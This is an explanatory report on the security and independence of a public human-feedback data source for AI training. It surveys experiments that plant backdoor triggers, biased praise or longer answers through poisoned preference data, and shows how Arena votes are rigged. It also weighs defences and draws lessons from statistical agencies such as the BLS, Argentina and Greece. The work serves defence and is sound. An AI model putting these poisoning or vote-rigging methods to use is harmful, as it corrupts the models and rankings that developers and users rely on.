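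A source could afford to supervise a random part of its sample and compare the results with the rest to measure how much AI use was distorting the unsupervised answers. Suppose 500 annotators judge a prompt under supervision and 40% choose response A, while 52% of several thousand unsupervised annotators choose it. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, and the source could report it without identifying who had cheated. Supervision might change what people are willing to say, especially about politics, so the source should begin with prompts on which nobody has a reason to hide their opinion.

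## Poisoning experiments and the theory of resistance

An annotator who is clearly human and working alone can still lie. Someone who wants chatbots to praise a company or favour a political party could pass every check on identity and attention, then vote for the responses that do so. How much harm this does depends on what the attacker controls.

One annotator controls their own votes and, in some projects, the prompts they write. A coordinated group controls more votes and can agree on what to promote. AI agents running extra accounts would have the same effect. A contractor that recruits and trains annotators could bias the votes from a whole country by changing what it tells them to look for, without most of them knowing. An insider who can edit the files can wait until the votes are in, work out which records matter most, and change or delete those.

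The possible attacks also depend on whether the attacker can write text. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes label-flip attacks, which reverse choices in a fixed set of comparisons, from injection attacks, which add new comparisons. If a public source supplies every prompt and response, its annotators can only flip labels. An insider, or a contractor that delivers finished files, could add new comparisons.

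### Early experiments on triggers and slanted answers

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful response to each as better. The annotator's aim is to create a backdoor, so that the chatbot behaves normally until someone types the word, then helps with any request. Rando and Tramèr used the roughly 42,500 comparisons in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's early dataset.

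Altering 212 of these comparisons (0.5%) was enough to corrupt a reward model. On test pairs containing the secret word, it rated the safer response higher only about 43% of the time, down from 73%. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't fall, so a developer running the usual tests would not have noticed the corruption.

Getting the backdoor into the finished chatbot was harder. In models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, it appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were false, or 3% if the attacker stuck to a single topic such as murder. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. But it may have been practical in Anthropic's dataset, where 5% is about 2,100 comparisons and the 28 busiest annotators averaged at least 3,000 each, counting both helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators also wrote the prompts for the responses they judged.

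An attacker may also want to change how a chatbot ordinarily behaves, without using a secret word. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model give longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by length. They reversed 5% of the labels in a safety dataset. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. When they chose the labels less carefully, answers grew by only 10 tokens and the harmful share rose to 13.7%, which a developer would be more likely to notice. Choosing carefully required searching the whole dataset and scoring it with a clean reward model. Wang and colleagues describe the attacker as an annotator, but an insider would be much better placed to do this.

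*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested injection by adding comparisons in which one response praised or criticised a target such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, increasing the dataset by 1 to 5%. The attack worked on an 11-billion-parameter model for 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the finished chatbot mentioned the target favourably in at least 95% of its answers, even when the question had nothing to do with it. Users would notice that quickly, so a real attacker would need something subtler. Criticism was harder to plant. Again, the reward model's accuracy on honest comparisons stayed the same.

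Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, seems to be easier to poison. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which false data making up 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor through DPO. There may also be no safe level of poisoning. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a 2024 set of tests, found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share of the data and the effect on the model.

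### Number or share

The operators of a public source need to know whether an attack's success depends on the share of false records or on their number. If an attack needs 5% of the data, an attacker must supply 50,000 false votes to a source with a million comparisons. If it needs 2,100 votes whatever the total, making the source larger doesn't protect it. At the average of 65 comparisons per person in Meta's Community Alignment, 50,000 votes would take about 770 dishonest annotators, and 2,100 would take about 33.

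The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from training data other than human feedback. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch on ordinary text with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the text.

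Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained finished chatbots on example answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones an attacker needed to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests. However, almost all the added examples were answers to harmless requests. They always included exactly as many honest refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so they didn't test whether a large supply of honest refusals would dilute the attack.

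Rando and Tramèr had reached the opposite conclusion for human feedback. At 3% poison, running the final stage of training twice planted the backdoor, but less firmly than one run at 5%, so they suggested that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of false prompts the model was trained on. This is weak evidence, because training on the same record twice isn't the same as training on two different records. They also never changed the size of the dataset, so the share and the number always rose together.

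Whether honest votes dilute an attack probably depends on what the attacker wants. If the goal is to make answers longer, every honest comparison between a long and a short answer works against the attack, so the share of false votes should matter. A hidden trigger relies on a secret word that no honest annotator uses, so honest votes don't contradict it, and the number of false votes should matter more. Nobody has tested this by separately varying the number of false votes and the size of a preference dataset. Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a 2025 analysis showing that an attacker may need to add a large set of false comparisons, but Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded in most of their attempts by adding only 2,000 to 3,500.

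### Attacks on two stages of training

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) experimented on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They planted the same trigger in both the example answers that a model first learns to imitate and the preference data used next.

Poisoning only the example answers worked at first, but training on clean preference data afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. Honest preference data from a public source could therefore suppress backdoors that came from elsewhere. But the backdoor remained in a weakened form. Poisoning 0.5% of the example answers and then 1% of DPO's preference data made the trigger work every time. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone made it work 93% of the time.

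Sanderson and colleagues describe these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to different datasets. The 0.5% is about 22 of the 4,500 refusals among the example answers. The combined attack therefore worked better and needed fewer false records.

With a separate reward model, false preference data alone had almost no effect, even at 5%, and the same was true of false examples alone. Combining the two largely succeeded, except in the smallest model. This conflicts with Rando and Tramèr, who report that their attack works even if the example answers are clean. The two teams used different models and measured success differently, and nobody has reconciled the results.

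| Experiment | Largest model | Data altered | Result | Attacker it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 13 billion | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the chatbot | Secret word unlocks harmful answers | Annotator who writes prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 billion | 5% of labels reversed | Answers about a third longer | Insider |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 11 billion | 1–5% added | Praise or criticism of a target | Contractor or insider |
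| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion, trained from scratch | 250 documents | Gibberish after a phrase | Anyone who can publish online |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 8 billion | 0.5% of refusals plus 1% of preferences | Trigger works every time with DPO | Someone with access to both datasets |

### Manipulating votes on Arena

Among the systems researchers have tried to rig, Arena is the closest to a public source of human feedback data. It hides the models' names to stop people voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that this is weak protection. A simple program that counts words could tell with over 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model.

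The researchers then added false votes to a copy of Arena's records. It took 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first place and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. Arena picks models at random, so the model an attacker wants to promote seldom appears, and casting those 696 votes required submitting about 45,000 prompts.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way round this. Arena calculates all the scores together with the Bradley-Terry model, so every vote affects every model a little. If the attacker's favourite model has often beaten model B, a false vote for B against model C raises B's score, and the favourite's score rises too because it has beaten a stronger opponent. By voting on every pair, an attacker with 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places, compared with four when voting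 only on pairs that included it. A few hundred votes were enough for smaller gains. A reward model also learns from all its comparisons together, so false votes about one subject could change its scores on another.

Neither team altered the real ranking, and Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate it. A high rank has probably become more valuable since then.

An insider could do much more damage than an outsider, with far fewer votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. In both, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and without those defeats it came first. The leaders were nearly tied, so someone with the whole file could find two votes that decided the order,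 though removing two at random would almost never change it.

On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the experts and the questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them. The same method changed the top team in a basketball ranking by removing 17 of 109,892 games, so rankings can be fragile near the top even when they aren't based on opinions or crowds.

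### The majority-reversal threshold

A little algebra shows how many dishonest annotators it takes to reverse a vote. Suppose a share *p* of honest annotators prefer response A, and a share *f* of all annotators are colluding to vote for B. A then gets (1 − *f*)*p* of the votes and loses its majority when that falls below one half, which happens when

$$f > \frac{2p - 1}{2p}$$

If 90% of honest annotators prefer A, attackers must make up more than 44.4% of the pool to reverse the majority. At 60% they need 16.7%, and at 52% only 3.8%. An insider who changes existing votes needs a smaller share, because each change takes one vote from A and gives one to B. Reversing a 60% majority means changing 10% of the votes, and a 52% majority only 2%.

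Contested questions are therefore the easiest to corrupt, and political groups and companies have the most reason to corrupt them. Corruption would also be hardest to detect on these questions, because with 1,000 annotators, a fall from 52% to just under 50% looks like ordinary chance.

Attackers can weaken a majority preference without reversing it. If 5% of annotators collude against a 60% majority for A, A's share of the votes falls to 57% and its lead in Bradley-Terry score falls from 0.41 to 0.28. A model trained on these votes would still favor A, but less than the public does.

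The threshold gives no protection against a hidden trigger. The attackers cast every vote on prompts that contain the secret word, so they have the majority there. In a source with a million comparisons, 2,000 such votes can change any overall percentage by at most 0.2 points. The source could publish accurate averages for every country and age group while its data contained a working backdoor.

### Limiting what each person can do

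Assigning prompts at random stops attackers from concentrating on the prompts where they would do the most harm. Suppose 5% of a large pool of annotators is colluding and ten people judge each prompt. If annotators choose their own prompts, ten colluders can fill all ten places on any prompt. If the source assigns prompts at random, the chance that colluders fill six or more of the ten places on a given prompt is about three in a million. Having one person write a prompt and another judge the responses would also block the attack that Rando and Tramèr simulated, unless the two were working together.

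This assumes the source controls the assignment and the colluders are a small part of the pool. It does nothing against a contractor who supplies all the annotators in a country. It also reduces accuracy, because people know best what they wanted from their own questions, and a stranger may misjudge the answers.

Limits on each person's influence make attackers recruit more people. With a limit of 100 comparisons each, 2,100 false votes would take 21 annotators instead of one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* expresses the cost of an attack as

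$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where *N* is the number of actions, *m* is the most that one account may take, and the other terms are the price of an account, the price of an action and the price of the program that identifies models. The brackets mean rounding up. With no limits and free actions, the total is little more than the $440 that the program cost. If Arena allowed 50 prompts per account, the 45,000 prompts in the earlier example would need 900 accounts. That would add $900 if accounts cost a dollar each and $45,000 if they cost $50. A limit is therefore only as good as the checks that stop one person from holding many accounts.

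Limits also discard honest contributors' work. A source with only 20 speakers of a language might need several hundred comparisons from each, and a limit of 100 would leave that language with too little data. The source could publish all the votes and apply the limit as a weight, so that developers working on that language could choose a higher limit and accept the risk.

Asking several people to judge each pair helps most where honest people already agree. Suppose 90% of honest annotators prefer A and 5% of the pool colludes for B. A single randomly chosen annotator picks B 14.5% of the time, while a majority of five picks B only 2.4% of the time. However, with five annotators per pair, the same budget covers a fifth as many prompts. If honest people split 52 to 48 in favor of A, the same colluders are enough to give B a majority of the pool, so asking more people doesn't help.

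### Training and voting rules that tolerate false votes

Robust training losses allow for the possibility that some labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed one for DPO in 2024. If *L*(*w*, *l*) is the usual loss when the record says that *w* beat *l*, and a share ε of the labels have flipped at random, the corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)\,L(w, l) - \varepsilon\,L(l, w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

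This equals the loss on the true labels when averaged over the random flips. For example, if 60% of people prefer A in a simple vote and a tenth of the labels flip, A's recorded share is 58%. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8 brings it back to 60%.

The guarantee depends on labels being flipped at random, but attackers choose which labels to flip. If a tenth of the pool colludes to favor B, A's recorded share is 54%, and the correction raises it only to 55%. If a fifth colludes, the recorded share is 48%, and the same correction lowers it to 47.5%, further from the truth. The correction also magnifies ordinary sampling error, by a quarter in this case. A worse problem for a public source is that the correction doesn't distinguish mistakes from honest disagreement. When 90% of people honestly prefer A and 10% honestly prefer B, a loss set for a 10% error rate treats the data as if everyone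 preferred A.

A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Majority vote between two responses is strategyproof if the vote settles only that pair, because voting against your favourite can only hurt it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more options, someone will sometimes gain by lying under any rule that can choose any of the options and doesn't always pick the same person's favourite. This result applies to projects that ask people to rank four answers and then combine the rankings to pick a winner. Wang and colleagues cite it as a reason why even professional annotators might misreport their preferences.

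Ratings on a scale can be combined so that nobody gains by misreporting, provided each person has an ideal point on the scale and likes results less the further they are from it. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that taking the median is strategyproof in this case. Suppose five people are rating how cautious a chatbot should be, and their ideal points are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 out of 100. The mean and the median are both 60. If the second person says 0 instead of 50, the mean falls to 50 but the median stays at 60. That person can move the median only by giving a rating above 60, which moves it further from their ideal point.

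The median also resists groups of dishonest raters, up to a point. If a tenth of the pool gives the lowest possible rating, the median falls to the 44th percentile of the honest ratings, and it can't fall below all of them until half the pool is dishonest. In a choice between A and B, however, the median is the majority's choice, so the threshold from the previous section still applies. The median also ignores how strongly the minority feels. If 60 people rate an answer 70 and 40 people rate it 0, the median is 70.

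These results also cover only votes that settle a single question. When votes train a reward model, a false vote on one prompt can benefit the voter on another, as it did on Arena. Using a strategyproof rule for each question therefore doesn't guarantee that the source as a whole is strategyproof.

A developer can apply the median to whole models instead. Suppose it divides annotators into 11 groups, trains a reward model on each group's votes, and scores every response by the median of the 11 scores. Five dishonest annotators can corrupt at most five models, so the median always lies within the range of the clean models' scores, even if the attackers have planted a hidden trigger. This guarantee fails once six or more colluders land in different groups, so the method protects against a few very active attackers but not a large ring. Each model also learns from only an eleventh of the data,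 and a preference that only a few of the models learn, such as one held by a small language community, has little effect on the median.

### Finding or isolating false data

Outlier detection assumes that false votes look unusual. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a test for Arena that compares each visitor's votes with the votes expected from an honest visitor. The test caught attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't include the model they favoured, but not those who followed the published ranking on such pairs. The paper therefore proposes publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that attackers who copy them repeat the errors and stand out. Adding more noise catches more attackers but makes the ranking less accurate for everyone else, which would be hard for a public source to justify.

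Min and colleagues tried discarding surprising votes. Their strictest filter removed any vote for a model whose chance of winning, based on past results, was below 30%. The attack still raised the target model six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest filter. On a given pair of models, the strictest filter would also delete the votes of up to 30% of honest voters because they were in the minority.

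The text of poisoned records isn't much help in detecting them either. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their false responses closely resembled genuine ones, and safety datasets deliberately include many harmful prompts. Detection is better used to find records worth checking by hand. Huang and colleagues used a method that lists the votes on which a ranking depends most, and it takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. A source could run it before publishing a close result and ask new annotators to judge the listed pairs again, without deleting anyone's vote.

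Using separate data for separate stages of training assumes that the same attacker hasn't reached both datasets. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to score answers from a poisoned chatbot, the reward model rarely picked answers that promoted the target until they were a majority of the candidates. They didn't train a chatbot with the reward model, so this is only indirect evidence of how well the defence works. The results from Sanderson and colleagues support the defence more for training with a reward model, where neither attack worked alone, than for DPO, where poisoning 2% of the preference data was enough on its own.

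Dividing one poisoned dataset at random between two stages wouldn't work, because both parts would contain the same share of false records. The two stages need data from different people and organisations. For instance, a developer could use a public source for preferences and write its own example answers. This costs more and leaves less data for each stage.

None of these methods reliably stops an insider, who can edit the votes after the source has assigned, limited and checked them. Protection against insiders depends on tamper-evident records, which let outsiders see that a file has changed.

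### Whether openness helps attackers

Published data help attackers somewhat. In a simulation with 25 models by Min and colleagues, an attacker who had Arena's individual votes raised a model by five places on average, while one who had only the public scores raised it by three. Public data would also make it easier to find the labels that matter most, as Wang and colleagues did.

But an attacker who knows which votes to change also needs a way to change them. Arena is easy to attack mainly because anyone can vote. A source can choose its own annotators and still publish everything it collects. It could also withhold each round's votes until the round ends and keep the next round's prompts secret, so that an attacker would have to plan using old data.

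Defenders gain more from openness than attackers do. Researchers found most of the weaknesses described here by experimenting on public datasets, including Anthropic's and Arena's. Souly and colleagues, who published their findings but not their code, point out that attackers have to act first, and defenders can then inspect the data and the trained model. That advantage grows with the number of people who can inspect them. A commercial vendor's annotators could poison a private dataset just as easily, and nobody outside the company could check it.

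A shared source does create one new danger, which is that if ten developers train on the same data, one successful attack reaches ten chatbots. Developers could reduce this risk by mixing in their own data, but that wouldn't help much if a hidden trigger needs only a fixed number of poisoned records, however large the dataset is. They should also test each new release on a small model before using it on a large one, and share the results with the other developers.

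### From small models to frontier training

Nearly all these experiments used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models could be easier or harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Sanderson and colleagues found that their smallest model resisted an attack that worked on larger ones, which suggests that bigger models may be easier to poison. Frontier developers also train in many rounds, use a great deal of AI feedback and test their models for bad behaviour. Any of these might remove a backdoor, but AI feedback might also spread it if the AI judge had been trained on the same poisoned data.

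Researchers also simulated the attackers by altering existing files, and in most cases nobody was checking. Nobody has hired annotators, asked some of them to cheat, and measured how many got past random assignment and attention tests. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The percentages in this section therefore show that such attacks are possible, but they don't establish how many false votes a public source can safely tolerate.

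A developer could safely test whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of false votes or the size of the dataset. It could plant a harmless trigger in a private copy of the public data, such as a phrase that makes the chatbot answer in German, and train the model as usual, varying the two quantities separately. The source could then limit each person's votes so that an attacker would need more accomplices than anyone could plausibly recruit.

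## The record of statistical agencies on independence and neutrality

Limits on what each annotator can do don't protect against a government or funder that controls the institution. Official statistical agencies have faced this danger for decades, because governments fund them and their figures on jobs and prices can cause a government to lose an election. Their history is the closest evidence on how a public source of feedback data might stay independent. But we can't tell from it how much difference each protection makes, because it consists of individual cases and strong legal protections tend to exist in countries whose politicians would mostly leave statisticians alone anyway.

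### Six protections and their equivalents

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) sets out the basic rules in two pages. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) gives American agencies much more detailed advice. The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) covers official statistics in Britain, but organisations outside government can adopt it voluntarily, so a public source of feedback data could adopt it from the start.

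Under all three, statisticians choose the methods. In Britain, a chief statistician must approve the methods, content and timing of each release. The National Academies add that an agency should select its own staff and publish its figures without political clearance. US law gives the Energy Information Administration the right to publish without such clearance. At a feedback source, a chief methodologist would make the final decisions on sampling, prompts, instructions and which annotators to exclude. The board could set the budget and ask for work on a subject, but it would have to put any request about methods in writing, and the source would publish it.

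The head of an agency also needs some security against dismissal. An earlier edition from the National Academies favoured giving heads a fixed term and requiring professional qualifications, with the US commissioner of labor statistics as an example. A feedback source could appoint its head for a single seven-year term, so that the head doesn't have to please the board to be reappointed. Its charter could list the grounds for dismissal and require a two-thirds vote with published reasons.

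Fixed release dates stop politicians from holding back bad news until after an election. British producers of official statistics publish a release calendar 12 months ahead, normally release figures at 9.30 in the morning, and have to explain any change of date. A feedback source should announce its release date before it collects feedback, because once the results are in, a developer may want them delayed until after its next product launch.

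Early access is more contentious. The British code limits it to people who produce or check the figures, but separate legislation lets ministers in many departments see the final version up to 24 hours ahead. The health department, DHSC, says this lets ministers account immediately for statistics on their policies. The Royal Statistical Society (2026), which represents statisticians, objects that the public then gets the figures with a prepared press line attached and may conclude that ministers control them. ONS, which runs the Labour Force Survey, allows no early access. In the US, the White House receives the monthly jobs figures the evening before they are released. About an hour before the release on June 1, 2018, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing the figures, and bond prices moved before the public knew that they were good.

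At a feedback source, developers would be in the same position as the ministers. A developer that saw the votes a week early could train on them before its competitors, or prepare an attack on results it disliked, so everyone should be able to download the data at the same minute. The source might make an exception if annotators found a dangerous flaw in a model, since the developer would need time to fix it. The source should then publish how long the delay lasted and the names of those who knew about the flaw.

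Confidentiality is harder for a feedback source than for a statistical agency. Under the UN principles, agencies keep individual answers strictly confidential and use them only for statistics. They can do this because they mostly publish totals. Developers need individual votes, which could identify the people who cast them, as PRISM's could. The source could publish votes under random codes and let only approved researchers see detailed profiles. But without a special law, it couldn't promise to refuse a court order for names. Its best protection would be to destroy the link between names and votes as soon as it no longer needs to contact or pay the annotator.

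Statistical agencies publish their corrections. The British code requires them to do so promptly, under a policy set in advance, and to explain the size of the change. Feedback data needs extra steps, because correcting faulty votes doesn't change a model already trained on them. The source should number each version of its data, keep the old versions, list the records it has removed and notify everyone who downloaded those records.

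The UN principles also entitle agencies to comment publicly when others misuse their statistics. A feedback source would need the same right whenever a developer trained on only the data that suited it and then claimed to have followed the public's views.

### The firing of the labor statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published weak jobs figures for July and reduced its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He explained the firing by writing that she had "faked" the jobs figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the new figures were "rigged" to make him and the Republicans look bad (quoted in Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, 2026). As evidence he cited earlier overestimates of 818,000 and 112,000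 jobs.

The bureau had found and published both errors itself, the larger one in August 2024 and the smaller one four days before the election. That is hard to reconcile with an attempt to help Harris. According to Bloom and colleagues, the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence. William Beach, whom Trump appointed as commissioner in his first term, said that a commissioner doesn't see the figures until staff have finished them.

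The bureau followed nearly all the rules in the codes, but its head was still removed. The accusation was based on the bureau's revisions, which the codes treat as a mark of honesty. A feedback source could face the same accusation if it disclosed that a result had changed after more annotators voted. It could reduce the risk by stating the likely size of its revisions beforehand, so that people can see whether a particular one is unusual.

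McEntarfer's four-year term gave her little protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* (2026) explains that a fixed term alone may discourage a president from removing someone but doesn't prevent it. Laws that allow dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty used to give much stronger protection. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without such a reason, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. Congress therefore probably couldn't give the head of a new federal data agency secure tenure. An organisation outside the government could still give its head secure tenure through its charter and employment contracts.

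### Estimating the cost of lost trust

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the damage using a daily index based on how many newspaper articles mention uncertainty about economic policy. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before August 1 and 378.0 in the week starting that day, a rise of 126.8 points. Comparing full weeks keeps differences between weekday and weekend news from distorting the result.

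Part of the rise came from other events, so the researchers estimated how much uncertainty a large revision normally causes, using the effects of earlier jobs reports going back to 1985. Subtracting this left a rise of 118.4 points. Of the 253 articles that mentioned uncertainty in the week after the firing, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau, so the researchers attributed 18.6% of the remaining rise, or 22 points, to the firing.

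To convert this into money, they used an earlier finding that a 90-point rise lasting a month goes with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. Applying that percentage to the whole economy for one week, with annual output of 31,098 billion dollars, gives

$$\frac{22}{90} \times 1.1\% \times \frac{12}{52} \times 31{,}098 \approx 19$$

or about 19 billion dollars of lost output, which the researchers round to 20 billion. The bureau's budget was 704 million dollars, and they conclude that trust in its statistics brings about $25 of benefit for every dollar spent.

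The result depends heavily on how much of the rise the firing caused:

| Basis for attributing the rise | Points attributed to the firing | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rise, after allowing for the revisions | 118.4 | $104 billion |
| Articles on McEntarfer compared with those on a Federal Reserve governor who resigned that day | 83.4 | $73 billion |
| Articles on uncertainty that mention McEntarfer or the bureau | 22.0 | $19 billion |

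Even the lowest estimate may be too high. An article that mentioned both uncertainty and the bureau could have been about the weak economy rather than the firing. Trump had also ordered new tariffs on dozens of countries the evening before, and counting articles cannot cleanly separate the effects of the tariffs from those of the firing. Industrial production swings more than the economy as a whole, so applying its percentage decline to total output probably exaggerates the loss. But the calculation assumes the uncertainty lasted only a week, and Bloom and colleagues argue that doubts about the data may last much longer than the headlines.

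The $25 figure compares the cost of a partial loss of trust with the bureau's entire budget, so it doesn't mean that another dollar of funding would earn $25. One of the researchers, Erica Groshen, ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, and McEntarfer commented on the paper. The study makes a reasonable case that an attack on a trusted agency can cost far more than running the agency. It provides no figure for a feedback source, which central banks wouldn't use to set interest rates.

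### Changes at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, rewrote its scientific integrity policy in August 2026 without announcing the change. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) reports that the old version, from January 2025, banned unjustified interference in data collection and analysis, and promised that findings would not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". The new version leaves this out. It took effect the day after the Census Bureau published an unsigned report about voting by non-citizens, from a team with ties to a think tank that former Trump officials had founded. Robert Santos, who led the bureau under President Biden, suspects that the department changed the policy to fit what it had already done, but nobody has shown this. The department did not answer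 NPR's questions.

The administration says it aims to restore confidence in science. The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) describes integrity as critical to public trust and cites Trump's 2025 order on "Gold Standard Science", which the department summarises as demanding rigorous, transparent and reproducible research. The new policy still forbids anyone, including political appointees, to falsify data, and it leaves in force the laws and regulations that require statistical agencies to be impartial.

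Its weakness is enforcement. An integrity officer chosen by the Commerce Secretary decides whether to investigate a complaint, picks the five department employees who investigate it, and makes the final decision on their report. Complaints against the Secretary's own staff go to the department's inspector general, and some bureaus can use their own procedures. But a statistician under political pressure would often have to complain to an official who reports to the department's second most senior political appointee. A feedback source should send complaints to someone whom neither its board nor its funders can appoint or dismiss.

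In June 2026, another order from the department took a decision about methods away from the statisticians by limiting the techniques that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis can use to stop people from being identified in published data. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), APDU, a group of data users, objects to the order and predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. The order has also indefinitely delayed new results from the American Community Survey.

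These changes were quick because the rules were only departmental policy. A feedback source should put its main protections in its founding charter, and changing them should require several months' public notice and the consent of an outside body.

Agencies can also decline without anyone interfering with a particular figure. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* counts more than 264,000 federal positions cut in the first 18 months of Trump's second term, and reports large losses among statisticians and researchers. The Center opposes many of the administration's policies and suspects that the cuts will hide the effects of those policies. The administration has presented them as a way to eliminate waste. Whatever the motive, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau lost expertise that will take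 time to replace, according to Heckman (2026) in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*.

A vacancy can do similar damage. Britain's rules give great authority to the National Statistician, but the Royal Statistical Society complained in August 2026 that the post had been empty for a worryingly long time. A feedback source should name a deputy who automatically takes over the head's powers if the post falls vacant.

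### Argentina and Greece

No evidence has emerged that anyone falsified American jobs figures. In Argentina, however, the government did take control of an official statistic. In early 2007 it removed the official in charge of the consumer price index. For years afterwards, official inflation stayed around 10% while private economists estimated more than 20%, and in 2011 the government began fining firms that published their own estimates. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation nearly three times the official rate. The same method gave results close to the official figures in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, so it probably didn't cause the gap in Argentina. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013.

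Outsiders caught this because anyone can look at prices. The public's opinion of a chatbot's answer isn't visible in that way, so to check a feedback source, another organisation would have to recruit its own sample and ask the same questions. It can do that only if the source publishes its prompts, responses and instructions in full.

Andreas Georgiou took over Greece's national statistics office in 2010 and raised the estimate of the 2009 government deficit to 15.4% of national output. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, accepted his figures, which made them credible, but Greek prosecutors still pursued him for years. In 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of his board. A feedback source's charter should therefore state plainly that the board doesn't vote on results, and the source should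 pay the legal costs of both current and former staff.

### Neutral procedures and balanced results

An independent institution can still lean to one side, if only because the people who want to work there have similar opinions. Whether it does depends on the definition of neutrality, which can mean a procedure that gives no side an advantage, whatever the results, or balanced results, where each side wins about equally often.

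Suppose a source puts 100 political prompts to a random sample of the public, and the majority prefers the more left-leaning answer on 60 of them. If the procedure was fair, the source should report 60. To get a balanced 50, it would have to overrule the public on ten prompts. But the 60 could also result from a biased choice of prompts, for example if most were about subjects on which the left happened to be popular, and the votes alone can't show whether that happened.

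Mirrored prompts can help because they treat both sides equally in the questions without requiring equal results. The source could ask for a poem praising a Democratic president and, in another session, a poem praising a Republican one. Each time, people would choose between a response that writes the poem and one that refuses. If they want the chatbot to write one poem and refuse the other, the source should report that double standard among the public. This method works less well for subjects with no natural mirror image, such as abortion.

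Instructions can bias the votes as easily as prompts can. In the 2020 election example, "Which answer is more accurate?" favours answers that name the winner, while "Which answer is more neutral?" favours answers that decline to take a position. Both questions sound fair, but whoever chooses between them may decide which answer wins.

Statistical agencies protect their neutrality partly by staying out of policy. According to the National Academies, they should neither recommend policies nor appear to serve any side, though they may explain what their data can and cannot support. A feedback source could similarly report how people voted and leave it to others to argue about how chatbots should behave. But it would have to write hundreds of new questions a year, which requires judgment, whereas an agency that measures unemployment can use a definition that most countries share.

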